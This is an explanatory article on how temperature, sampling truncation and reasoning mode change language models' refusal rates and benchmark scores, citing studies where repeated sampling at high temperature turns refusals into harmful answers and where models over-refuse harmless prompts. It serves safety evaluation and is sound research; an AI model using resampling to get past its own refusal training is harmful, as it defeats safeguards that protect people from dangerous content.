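Responses that open differently are often still refusals. At temperature 2.0, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples on the 91 refused requests departed from the greedy answer within four tokens, but almost half of those still began like a refusal. Howard and colleagues build on a 2023 finding that decoding settings alone can weaken a model's safety training.

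### How many refusals survive sampling

Howard and colleagues measured the effect on seven open-weight models, using 2,650 prompts from three public collections, JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. A model should refuse 1,300 of these prompts and answer the other 1,350. Each model responded to every prompt once with greedy decoding, then ten times at each of three temperatures, with different random seeds. None of the models used a reasoning phase, and the output limit was 128 tokens.

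Three classifier models judged by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal, and a separate detector flagged incoherent text. A greedy refusal "survives" in a sample if the sampled answer is also a coherent refusal. The survival columns of the table show averages across the three collections. The last two columns give the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent non-refusal.

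| Model | Survival at 1.0 | Survival at 2.0 | Any of ten fails at 1.0 | Any of ten fails at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 91.5% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.4% | 93.3% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.9% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 97.6% | 94.6% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 95.2% | 88.3% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 96.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
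| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 15.6% |

Average survival was 96.8% at temperature 1.0, 95.1% at 1.5 and 91.9% at 2.0. A temperature of 2.0 is far above normal use, so the figures for 1.0 better reflect what most users get. Even at 1.0, about one in nine refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts.

Howard and colleagues used the developers' default or recommended truncation settings for six of the models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a different truncation method because, in a pilot run with its default top-p of 0.9, 99.97% of its output at temperature 2.0 was incoherent. This change may partly explain its place in the table.

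Losing a refusal can be an improvement, because the models refused some harmless prompts. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 1,107 refusals under greedy decoding, 88 were of harmless prompts. The published figures imply that about 72% of those 88 remained refusals at temperature 2.0, compared with 92.5% of its refusals of harmful prompts. At temperature 1.0, the shares were about 81% and 96%. Sampling therefore removed a larger share of this model's mistaken refusals than of its justified ones.

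Howard and colleagues propose starting each answer with greedy decoding and comparing its first tokens with a list of known refusal openings. If the text keeps matching, the user gets the greedy refusal. Otherwise the software discards those tokens and samples an answer from the beginning. The method raised average survival at temperature 2.0 to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model does not refuse. It also preserves mistaken refusals, so the models answered fewer harmless prompts than with ordinary sampling.

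### From one sample to ten

If every refused prompt had the same 91.9% chance of surviving each sample, and the ten samples were independent, the share of prompts with at least one failure would be

$$1 - 0.919^{10} \approx 57\%$$

The measured shares at temperature 2.0 run from 14.5% to 38.2%. Samples with different seeds are effectively independent, so the faulty assumption is that all prompts are equally likely to fail. When prompts differ, the pass@k formula gives the expected share of prompts that fail at least once, with $k = 10$ and a non-refusal in place of a right answer. For a given average chance of failure, that share is largest when every prompt has the same chance. Suppose that 80 of 100 prompts never fail and the other 20 fail 40.5% of the time. The average is still 8.1% per sample, but only about 20% of the prompts fail at least once in ten attempts, because extra attempts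 mostly produce repeated failures on the same prompts.

Incoherent text explains a smaller part of the gap, because it lowers survival but doesn't count toward the any-of-ten figure. When Qwen2.5-7B sampled answers at temperature 2.0 to the harmful prompts it had refused, 6.2% of the samples were coherent non-refusals and 1.2% were incoherent or unclassifiable. If every prompt had the same 6.2% chance of a coherent non-refusal on each attempt, 47% of prompts would produce at least one in ten attempts, still far above the 25% measured across all its refusals.

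Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that prompts vary widely in how often they produce harmful answers. They gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, collected one greedy answer to each, then drew 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1.0. The table lists the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

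| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82% of the requests, even in 10,000 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B score the same under greedy decoding but end up ten points apart, a difference that wouldn't show up in a single greedy run.

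Results from so many samples depend heavily on the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model refused every time. Olmo-3-7B's figure was only 17.9%, so the judge must have been more accurate than that on its refusals. It may have been less accurate on other models.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the scoring method. The paper collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests at Ollama's default temperature of 0.8. Under one automatic scoring method, every request had at least one answer that counted as a successful jailbreak. Under two other methods, 80% and 50% of requests did.

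The average over samples measures what happens when people ask once, while the any-of-ten figure measures what a persistent user can get. A paper that reports the second kind of figure needs to state the number of attempts, because the figure rises with that number.

### How repeatable a refusal is

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

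| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The labels changed even at temperature 0, partly because greedy decoding on the server was not deterministic. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times for only 17.6% of the requests. For nine requests, the judge also gave different labels to five identical answers from Qwen. Larsen had set the temperature of the tested model but not that of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which therefore ran at the interface's default of 1.0.

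Many of the label changes involve partial compliance, the category between compliance and refusal. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, labels changed for 24.9% of requests on average. Counting partial compliance as compliance lowers the figure to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowers it to 11.4%. The kind of request also matters. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this measure, 89% of requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Some of the instability therefore involves requests where it is debatable whether the model should refuse.

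For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of five answers at the same setting 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. Greedy decoding therefore gives a more repeatable refusal score, but many users run the model at other settings.

The number of samples an evaluator needs depends on how rare the failures are. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that evaluations with one to three samples per prompt underestimate the risk of failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates of the failure risk stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples. That is enough to find frequent failures, but a prompt with no failures in 50 samples could still fail up to about 6% of the time. Some of the failures that Angell and colleagues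 counted appeared only after thousands of attempts.

### Does a higher temperature mean fewer refusals?

Howard and colleagues' survival figures cover only prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so they can only fall from 100%. Sampling can also make the model refuse prompts that it had answered, so these figures alone aren't enough to answer this question. The next table covers all the prompts (1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless) in WildJailbreak, the largest of the three collections.

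| Model | Harmful refused, greedy | Harmful refused, 2.0 | Harmless answered, greedy | Harmless answered, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 73.2% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% | 78.7% | 91.9% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% | 88.3% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76.9% | 75.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
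| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 71.9% | 94.2% | 93.0% |

All seven models refused fewer harmful prompts at temperature 2.0. The drop was under 3 points in five of them, well below the 8.9-point spread that Pape and colleagues found between engines on a safety benchmark. Five models also answered slightly more harmless prompts, so sampling seems to have made them a little less likely to refuse either kind of prompt.

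Qwen3.8-27B got worse on both measures. Both count incoherent text as a failure, and as much as 7% of the model's output on WildJailbreak was incoherent, so incoherence accounts for part of the apparent drop in safety.

Gemma 4 E2B was an exception to this pattern on XSTest, refusing slightly more of the harmful prompts at temperature 2.0 (85.1%) than under greedy decoding (83.5%). The overall effect can also be very small at ordinary temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B correctly refused harmful prompts or answered harmless ones 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the collection, and its scores at temperature 1.0 were within 0.2 percentage points of those under greedy decoding.

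Larsen found movement in the opposite direction. Across four models, full compliance with harmful requests was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature, 1.0. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request. Running the models without sampling truncation makes this more likely. Some answers may also have moved from full to partial compliance. Either way, the lower figure is weak evidence that a higher temperature makes a model safer.

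A response can be harmless without being a refusal. In Howard and colleagues' study, among prompts that a model had answered harmlessly with greedy decoding, the judges marked only 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at temperature 2.0 as harmful.

### How automatic scoring goes wrong

The simplest way to score refusals is to search each answer for standard phrases such as "I'm sorry". This becomes less reliable as the temperature rises, because the model words its refusals in more varied ways. For the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused greedily, a phrase list and the panel of three judges gave very different results:

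| Samples counted as refusals | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Panel of judges | 95.6% | 92.5% |

An evaluator using the phrase list would report a 25-point drop, while the panel's figures show a 3-point drop. The list misses refusals such as a response containing "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice" followed by a statement that the requested act is illegal.

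Incoherent text can push the refusal score in either direction. It rarely contains a refusal phrase, so phrase matching tends to count it as compliance, while a harmful-content classifier may count it as safe. Two teams using these methods could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same answers. With Llama 3.1 8B's default truncation, 70.5% of the output was incoherent at temperature 1.5. Howard and colleagues scored incoherence separately for this reason.

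A short output-token limit cuts off longer answers, so a scorer can't see how they would have ended. In one study, non-refusals averaged 122 to 127 tokens under a limit of 128, so most of them must have been unfinished. A model that begins to comply but would have declined after the cutoff would count as compliant. One that opens with a long warning and would then have given the requested content could count as refusing.

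Howard and colleagues also checked for answers that open like compliance but decline before the limit. Only 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals did this, and the decline typically began about 22 tokens in. Late refusals are therefore probably rare for these models, though the check could not detect any that began after token 128.

Judges that read the whole answer make mistakes too. When three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, the panel agreed with their majority on 45. The panel labelled the other five as refusals, but most of the researchers did not. Two of those five declined requests about fictional things, such as Sherlock Holmes's medical records, and it is unclear whether saying that no such records exist counts as a refusal.

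In Larsen's data, the refusal rate depended on which model judged the answers. Of the same 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 87.0% as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 80.4%, mainly because Claude more often labelled hedged answers as partial compliance. This 6.6-point gap is wider than most of the gaps between greedy decoding and temperature 2.0 in the WildJailbreak table.

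### Reasoning and refusals

A reasoning model's first tokens are part of its reasoning, and they can affect refusal in much the same way. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025) found that in distilled models, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning can fully determine whether the model refuses. When they fixed the whole reasoning text and sampled only the answer, the outcome varied much less.

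In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of four open-weight reasoning models to predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first reasoning token. Given one prompt that ended in a refusal and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, sampling a new continuation usually led to the same decision.

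They also compared the models with reasoning on and off, drawing 32 answers per prompt in each mode and taking the majority label. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of prompt, so a benchmark with only harmful prompts would make reasoning look good for GPT-OSS-20B and bad for the other three.

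Other studies disagree about the direction even within one model family. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found that reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier, made mid-sized ones refuse more, and made the 235-billion-parameter model riskier again. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found an increase in harmful answers at all three sizes it tested, using 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak:

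| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The two studies used different prompts and judges, and either difference could explain their conflicting results. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) offers some support for the second result, since cutting the reasoning short raised refusals in models with poor safety scores.

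There is less evidence on effort levels than on switching reasoning on or off. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that higher effort increased refusals when a model had to infer the harmful aim from a long text, though unsafe answers still occurred. Extra reasoning could plausibly help a model recognise the aim in that task, but effort may not have the same effect on requests that state their aim openly, which most of the studies above used.

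Developers' own safety results also depend on the set-up. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 rarely gave harmful answers to single requests and refused few harmless ones. It handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. An outside evaluator who repeats the test through the API may therefore score the same model lower.

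## Developer-recommended settings versus one setting for all models

An evaluator comparing several models can run each at its developer's recommended settings or run them all at the same settings. Evaluators who keep a harness's defaults often use the same temperature for every model without meaning to.

### What developers recommend and why

Developers publish recommended settings in research papers, API documentation and model cards, the pages that describe models on sites such as Hugging Face. Hosting providers and inference engine makers then copy the values into their own guides.

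DeepSeek explained its decoding settings for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Greedy decoding had led to more repetition and large differences between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. DeepSeek therefore sampled 4 to 64 answers per question at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and reported the average. It sampled 64 answers per question for AIME and GPQA, 16 for MATH and Codeforces, and 8 for LiveCodeBench.

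Repetition and variation between checkpoints are reasons to avoid greedy decoding, but neither favours a temperature of 0.6 over 0.5 or 1.0. A model stuck in a loop loses points. Variation between checkpoints is a measurement problem, because one greedy answer that flips from right to wrong moves the score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 by 3.3 points. Averaging 64 samples reduces this effect.

DeepSeek's advice has also changed from model to model. The company preferred a temperature of 0.3 for V3-0324. vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0 as the recommended values for that 2026 model. For the August version of V4 Pro, DeepSeek recommends a top-p of 0.95 for agent tasks and 1.0 otherwise.

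In its Qwen3 model card, the Qwen team warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can cause endless repetition and worse performance. For the earlier QwQ-32B, the team recommended temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k between 20 and 40, according to *QwQ-32B*, a guide by Unsloth, a company that distributes converted models. Newer cards give different values for different uses. For Qwen3.6, Qwen recommends temperature 0.6 and no presence penalty for web development with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it recommends temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and a presence penalty of 1.5.

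Even a single model card can recommend conflicting settings. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel, a user of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, pointed out that the model's card gives two sets of values for reasoning tasks with thinking switched off: top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 in one section, and top-p 1.0 and top-k 40 in another. Two teams could therefore both follow the card and evaluate the model with different settings.

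Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving temperature at 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models. Google says it optimised their reasoning for that value and that lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly in complex mathematics. It gives no figures for the size of the effect.

Google has since turned the recommendation into a restriction. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), it deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its interface in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* confirms that this model ignores custom values, so Gemini 3.7 Flash is not the only Google model that does, although it is the only one in Dai and Fan's catalogue. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove the three fields. Schmalbach, a software developer who blogs about language models, cites Google's migration guide in reporting that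 future model generations will reject requests that contain them.

### Do developers follow their own advice?

Developers mostly test their models with the settings they recommend. The table compares the recommended values with those developers used for their published results or set in their own test programs.

| Model | Recommended | Developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | temperature 1.0 on reasoning and knowledge tests |
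| gpt-oss | temperature 1.0 | temperature 1.0 by default in OpenAI's test script |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | temperature 1.0 (default) | temperature 1.0, except SciCode at 0 |
| Kimi K3 | temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 (1.0 for agent tasks) | the same |
| Qwen3.5 | temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, presence penalty 1.5 for general thinking tasks | temperature 0.6, otherwise the same; 1.0 for video |

DeepSeek's own results come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Son and colleagues report OpenAI's guidance for gpt-oss. For Kimi K3, Unsloth's *kimi k3* lists the values for users, and Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes the benchmark runs. The card gives a temperature only for K3. It takes many of the competitors' scores from leaderboards and other companies, so it doesn't show which sampling settings produced them.

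The exception for SciCode, a programming benchmark, comes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Moonshot used SciCode's official temperature of 0 instead of its own default. Settings can therefore also come from a benchmark's creators, who may have chosen them before the models being tested existed.

Qwen's case is less clear because the recommendation comes from its card for the 9-billion-parameter model, while the benchmark settings come from its card for the 2-billion-parameter model. Qwen's advice may differ between the two models, and it also varies by task. Either difference could explain the lower temperature. The benchmark runs also used a presence penalty of 1.5, so copying only the temperature and top-p from the footnote will not reproduce Qwen's test.

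### What evaluation harnesses do by default

Epoch AI compared how four widely used programs run GPQA-Diamond.

| Program | Maintainer | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI | 0 for models reached through an interface |
| simple-evals | OpenAI | 0.5 |
| openbench | Groq | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss test script | OpenAI | 1.0 |

OpenAI maintains two of these programs, and their defaults differ. An evaluator who tests gpt-oss through an API with lm-evaluation-harness's default settings requests greedy decoding, although OpenAI recommends a temperature of 1.0 for the model. The programs also word the question differently, and openbench adds a system message, which the gpt-oss script does not.

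In Epoch AI's trials of gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures. That difference, about 12 correct answers out of 198 questions, was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a large effect for this model on this benchmark, but it can't rule out a small one. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two temperatures takes about 21 runs at each, by the formula given earlier. The test also varied the prompt, so small effects of prompt and temperature could have cancelled out.

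### The case for recommended settings

Supporters of recommended settings argue that a benchmark should measure what a model can do. They say that developers tune a model under particular sampling settings, and that other settings understate its ability. If all of this is true, each model should run at its developer's recommended settings.

The training method for DeepSeek-R1 supports the claim about tuning. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The training program then calculates how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of its group:

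$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model samples four answers, and the one right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The right answer has an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. With greedy decoding, all four answers would normally be identical, so every reward would equal the mean and the comparison would provide no training signal.

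R1 therefore had to learn from sampled answers. This doesn't imply that a model does best at its exact training temperature, or that developers recommend that temperature. They may have tried several values on finished models and recommended the one that scored well.

The claim that settings other than the developer's recommended ones understate a model's performance is true in some cases and doubtful in others. Greedy decoding clearly hurts models that often loop, such as the small DeepSeek-R1 distillations, but it made almost no difference to QwQ-32B's score on a tool-use benchmark. There is much less evidence that a model loses points at temperature 0.6 when its developer recommends 1.0. Epoch AI found no significant effect in gpt-oss, and Google gives no data to support its warning about Gemini.

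A drop in score can change a ranking only if it differs between models. If a temperature of 0.6 lowered every model's score by two points, the order would stay the same. The argument for recommended settings is therefore strongest when the alternative is greedy decoding and the comparison includes both small distilled models and models that rarely loop.

Whether a benchmark should measure what a model can do depends on the benchmark's purpose. Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for agent tests, where the software around the model matters more than the temperature. According to Epoch AI, a standard set-up is usually enough to compare models, but measuring the limits of current capability requires the best products available. Someone choosing a model for a company may want neither and care only about the settings the company will use.

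Testing safety only at the recommended settings is also a poor choice. Developers pick those settings to get good answers, but someone who wants a harmful answer from an open-weight model can use any settings they like.

### The case for one setting

If all models use one setting, evaluators don't have to look up or interpret each developer's advice, and no developer can gain an advantage by giving better advice than a competitor. Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *GPTNT*, with a test based on the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One model sees a bomb, another has the manual for defusing it, and they must exchange messages to solve the bomb's puzzles before time runs out.

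Parekh and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0.6, the value recommended for InternVL, the weakest of their models. They had seen loops at 0.3 or below, which are especially harmful here because the game's clock keeps running while a model writes. Using InternVL's setting protects the model most likely to break down, but it assumes that stronger models can cope with a temperature chosen for another model. The main result can't confirm this assumption because no model defused a bomb in real time.

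Parekh and colleagues used a single temperature but left top-p, top-k and the penalties at each provider's defaults, so the settings were also less uniform than the single temperature suggests. At temperature 0.6, the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 82%, 15% and 3%. A host with a default top-p of 0.8 would keep only the first token, making the choice greedy, while a host with a default of 1.0 would keep all three.

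Setting every parameter to the same value would still not make two models equally random, because the gaps between logits differ from model to model. If another model gave the same three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0, it would have the same probabilities at temperature 1 as the first model has at 0.5.

Evaluators can no longer make this choice for many current models. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) used DeepSeek's own interface, where thinking mode didn't accept a temperature. GPT-5 did not reliably support temperature 0, so the researchers ran it at temperature 1 with low reasoning effort to make its output as repeatable as the interface allowed. Low effort may reduce the number of random choices in an answer, but it can also make the model worse at the task.

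### What happened when Soohak followed each developer

Son and colleagues took the opposite approach in Soohak, their benchmark of new mathematics problems, and aimed to follow each provider's recommendation. They ran the Gemini, GPT and gpt-oss models at temperature 1.0, and the Claude, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models at 0.6. They left top-p and top-k at the providers' defaults.

The temperature of 0.6 that Son and colleagues used for Kimi K2.5 looks wrong. Moonshot AI gives 1.0 as the default for the K2-thinking series, and vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.7-Code* recommends 1.0 for that model's thinking mode. Users can't change K2.5's temperature on Moonshot's own service. Son and colleagues may have used another host, or may have taken 0.6 from advice for a different mode. Following developers' recommendations thus adds a source of error, since a researcher has to find the right value for every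 model, version and mode.

Different temperatures also make it harder to interpret scores that combine several attempts. Son and colleagues sampled three answers per question and reported both the average score and pass@3. These are the results for two open-weight models on the easier Mini set:

| Model | Temperature | Average score | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.6 | 66.1% | 74.9% |
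| gpt-oss-120b | 1.0 | 61.0% | 75.2% |

Kimi leads by five points on average score but trails very slightly on pass@3. A higher temperature tends to raise pass@3, so the different settings could explain part of this. The models themselves seem to matter more, because the gap between pass@3 and average score differed little between the two temperatures. It averaged 10.2 points among the five models at 1.0 and 9.4 points among the six at 0.6. Settling the question would require running both models at both temperatures.

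### Reporting a range

An evaluator can report results under both approaches. Suppose model A scores 78% at its recommended settings and 75% at a common temperature of 0.6, while model B scores 76% under both. A leads at the recommended settings but falls behind B at the common temperature. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons gives readers a ranking that depends on a choice they may not know about. If A had led in both, readers could rank the models without deciding which approach was right.

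The extra runs cost money, but the evaluator can instead split the planned runs between the two settings. With ten runs at each setting and a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. A smaller gap may be only noise, so the evaluator should publish the uncertainty at each setting along with the highest and lowest scores. Models with locked settings can have only one score, which the table should label as the developer's configuration.

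For most comparisons of capability, testing each model at both its recommended settings and one common setting seems the best use of a limited budget. The first result shows the performance a careful user could get, and the second shows whether the ranking depends on using the recommended settings. Greedy decoding is a poor common setting for reasoning models because they can get stuck repeating text, though it is still a default in a popular evaluation harness.

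### When the benchmark chooses the settings

Recommended settings can favour a developer if it chose them by testing on the same benchmark. Epoch AI warns that customising the test software for each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting the software until the score goes up. Sampling settings carry the same risk, as the earlier calculation for AIME'24 showed.

The risk is greatest on old public tests. Developers have had years to see how their models score on GPQA-Diamond, and they rarely explain how they chose a recommended value. The risk is much smaller on Soohak because its problems were new and Son and colleagues kept them private, so developers could hardly have picked a temperature to suit them.

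An outside evaluator can limit the problem by fixing all settings before seeing any scores, or by choosing them on a separate set of questions. Using a different value for each benchmark is more suspicious than using one value for a whole kind of task. Moonshot's use of top-p 0.95 for single-step tests and 1.0 for agent tests is fairly reassuring because it is a simple rule that users can also follow.

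### A methods statement that a stranger could use

Some recent papers describe their settings well. *Reasoning Core* (2026) reports that its requests to DeepSeek V4 went through OpenRouter to the host DeepInfra without overriding any generation parameters. It lists OpenRouter's defaults for temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p and all three penalties, along with an output limit of 8,192 tokens. Readers also need to know the reasoning mode to judge that limit, because vLLM's guide calls for a context window of at least 393,216 tokens for V4 Pro's highest effort level.

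*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) reports using different settings for different models in part of its evaluation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used its default effort with up to 24,000 output tokens per call, while the 9-billion-parameter models ran at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 with at most 12,000. Because the paper reports these limits, a reader who suspects that the lower one held the smaller models back can raise it in a new run.

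*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* used DeepSeek's interface when the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" both pointed to V4-Flash. Those names could point to another model later, so a paper should also give the version behind the name and the date of the run.

Here is a statement for an invented test, with invented results:

> We tested gpt-oss-120b on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond from 1 to 3 December 2026. We ran OpenAI's weights as released (revision 4e1c2ab) with vLLM 0.25.0 on our own server with eight H200 GPUs. For every request, we used temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, top-k off, min-p 0, repetition penalty 1.0, presence and frequency penalties 0, high reasoning effort and an output limit of 100,000 tokens. The temperature follows OpenAI's advice, and we fixed all settings before the first run. We used the prompt and answer parser from simple-evals (revision 7d03f19)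 with no system message. Over ten runs with seeds 1 to 10, the average score was 77.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. Eight of the 1,980 answers reached the output limit, and we counted them as wrong. No request failed. We have published all requests, answers and server logs.

The statement lists even settings that have no effect, such as a repetition penalty of 1.0, because another engine or a later version might have a different default. If the requests had gone through a router, the statement would also need to name the host and explain how the researchers checked that the host received the values. For a model with locked settings, the researchers could only write that the developer controls the temperature, and give the exact model version and the date.

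## Telling a settings difference from other differences between hosts

Suppose an open-weight model scores 78% on a benchmark through one host and 70% through another. Different decoding settings are one of several possible explanations, and an evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

| Possible cause | What differs | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding setting | How the engine picks a token | The gap closes when both hosts verifiably use the same values |
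| Precision | The logits | Greedy answers drift from those of a full-precision copy |
| Prompt template | The text the model reads | The hosts report different numbers of prompt tokens |
| Engine bug | Anything | The gap closes after an update, or on another engine |
| Failed requests | Some answers are missing | The error log, or a score without the failures |
| Chance | The random draws | The gap shrinks with more runs |

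Settings differences can overlap with other differences between hosts. The reasoning effort of gpt-oss is set by a line in the prompt, so a faulty template can change it. A repetition penalty and quantization can both change greedy answers, so a changed answer alone doesn't show which one caused it.

### Chance and failed requests

Epoch AI tested hosts of five open models on GPQA-Diamond: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Scores differed between hosts for every model, by varying amounts. To save money, Epoch AI averaged only four runs per host instead of the usual 8 to 32. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the four-run averages of two identical hosts can easily differ by up to 2.8 points. Among ten identical hosts, the best and worst would be about 3 points apart on average.

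Failed requests can cause larger score differences between hosts. Several hosts of GLM-4.6, including DeepInfra, Parasail and GMICloud, rejected requests because they were receiving too many, and Epoch AI counted those questions as wrong in this comparison. If a model would score $S$ without failures and a share $f$ of its requests permanently fails, its recorded score is $(1-f)S$. A 10% failure rate therefore lowers a score of 78% to about 70%.

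The harness can also record a failure as an answer. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent small models requests that included a list of tools. Ollama rejected these requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before the models ran. After its retries failed, the harness stored a general error message as the model's reply, so a simple count gave both models 0% valid tool calls. The same weights produced answers on llama.cpp. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt text instead, every reply that Gemma-3-4B completed contained a valid call. By default, vLLM also refused the original request, while SGLang accepted it but returned the call as plain text.

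### Eleven hosts of gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort on AIME 2025 through eleven hosts, 32 times each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records the median scores from the first chart and from an update on August 20.

| Host | First chart | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
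| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

On the 30-question test, Azure first scored four questions below the leaders. Microsoft's Lucas Pickup confirmed that the cause was an old version of vLLM, which ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. After an update, Azure matched the leaders.

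Of the five low scores, only Azure's has been confirmed to come from settings. CompactifAI's probably has a different cause, since the company sells heavily compressed models, which Willison thinks helps explain its score. Groq caught up after an unspecified fix. Amazon's score had no explanation at the time. Epoch AI later found that effort levels sent through OpenRouter did not reach Amazon's Bedrock, which may or may not be related. Parasail's gap is a single question, which could be chance.

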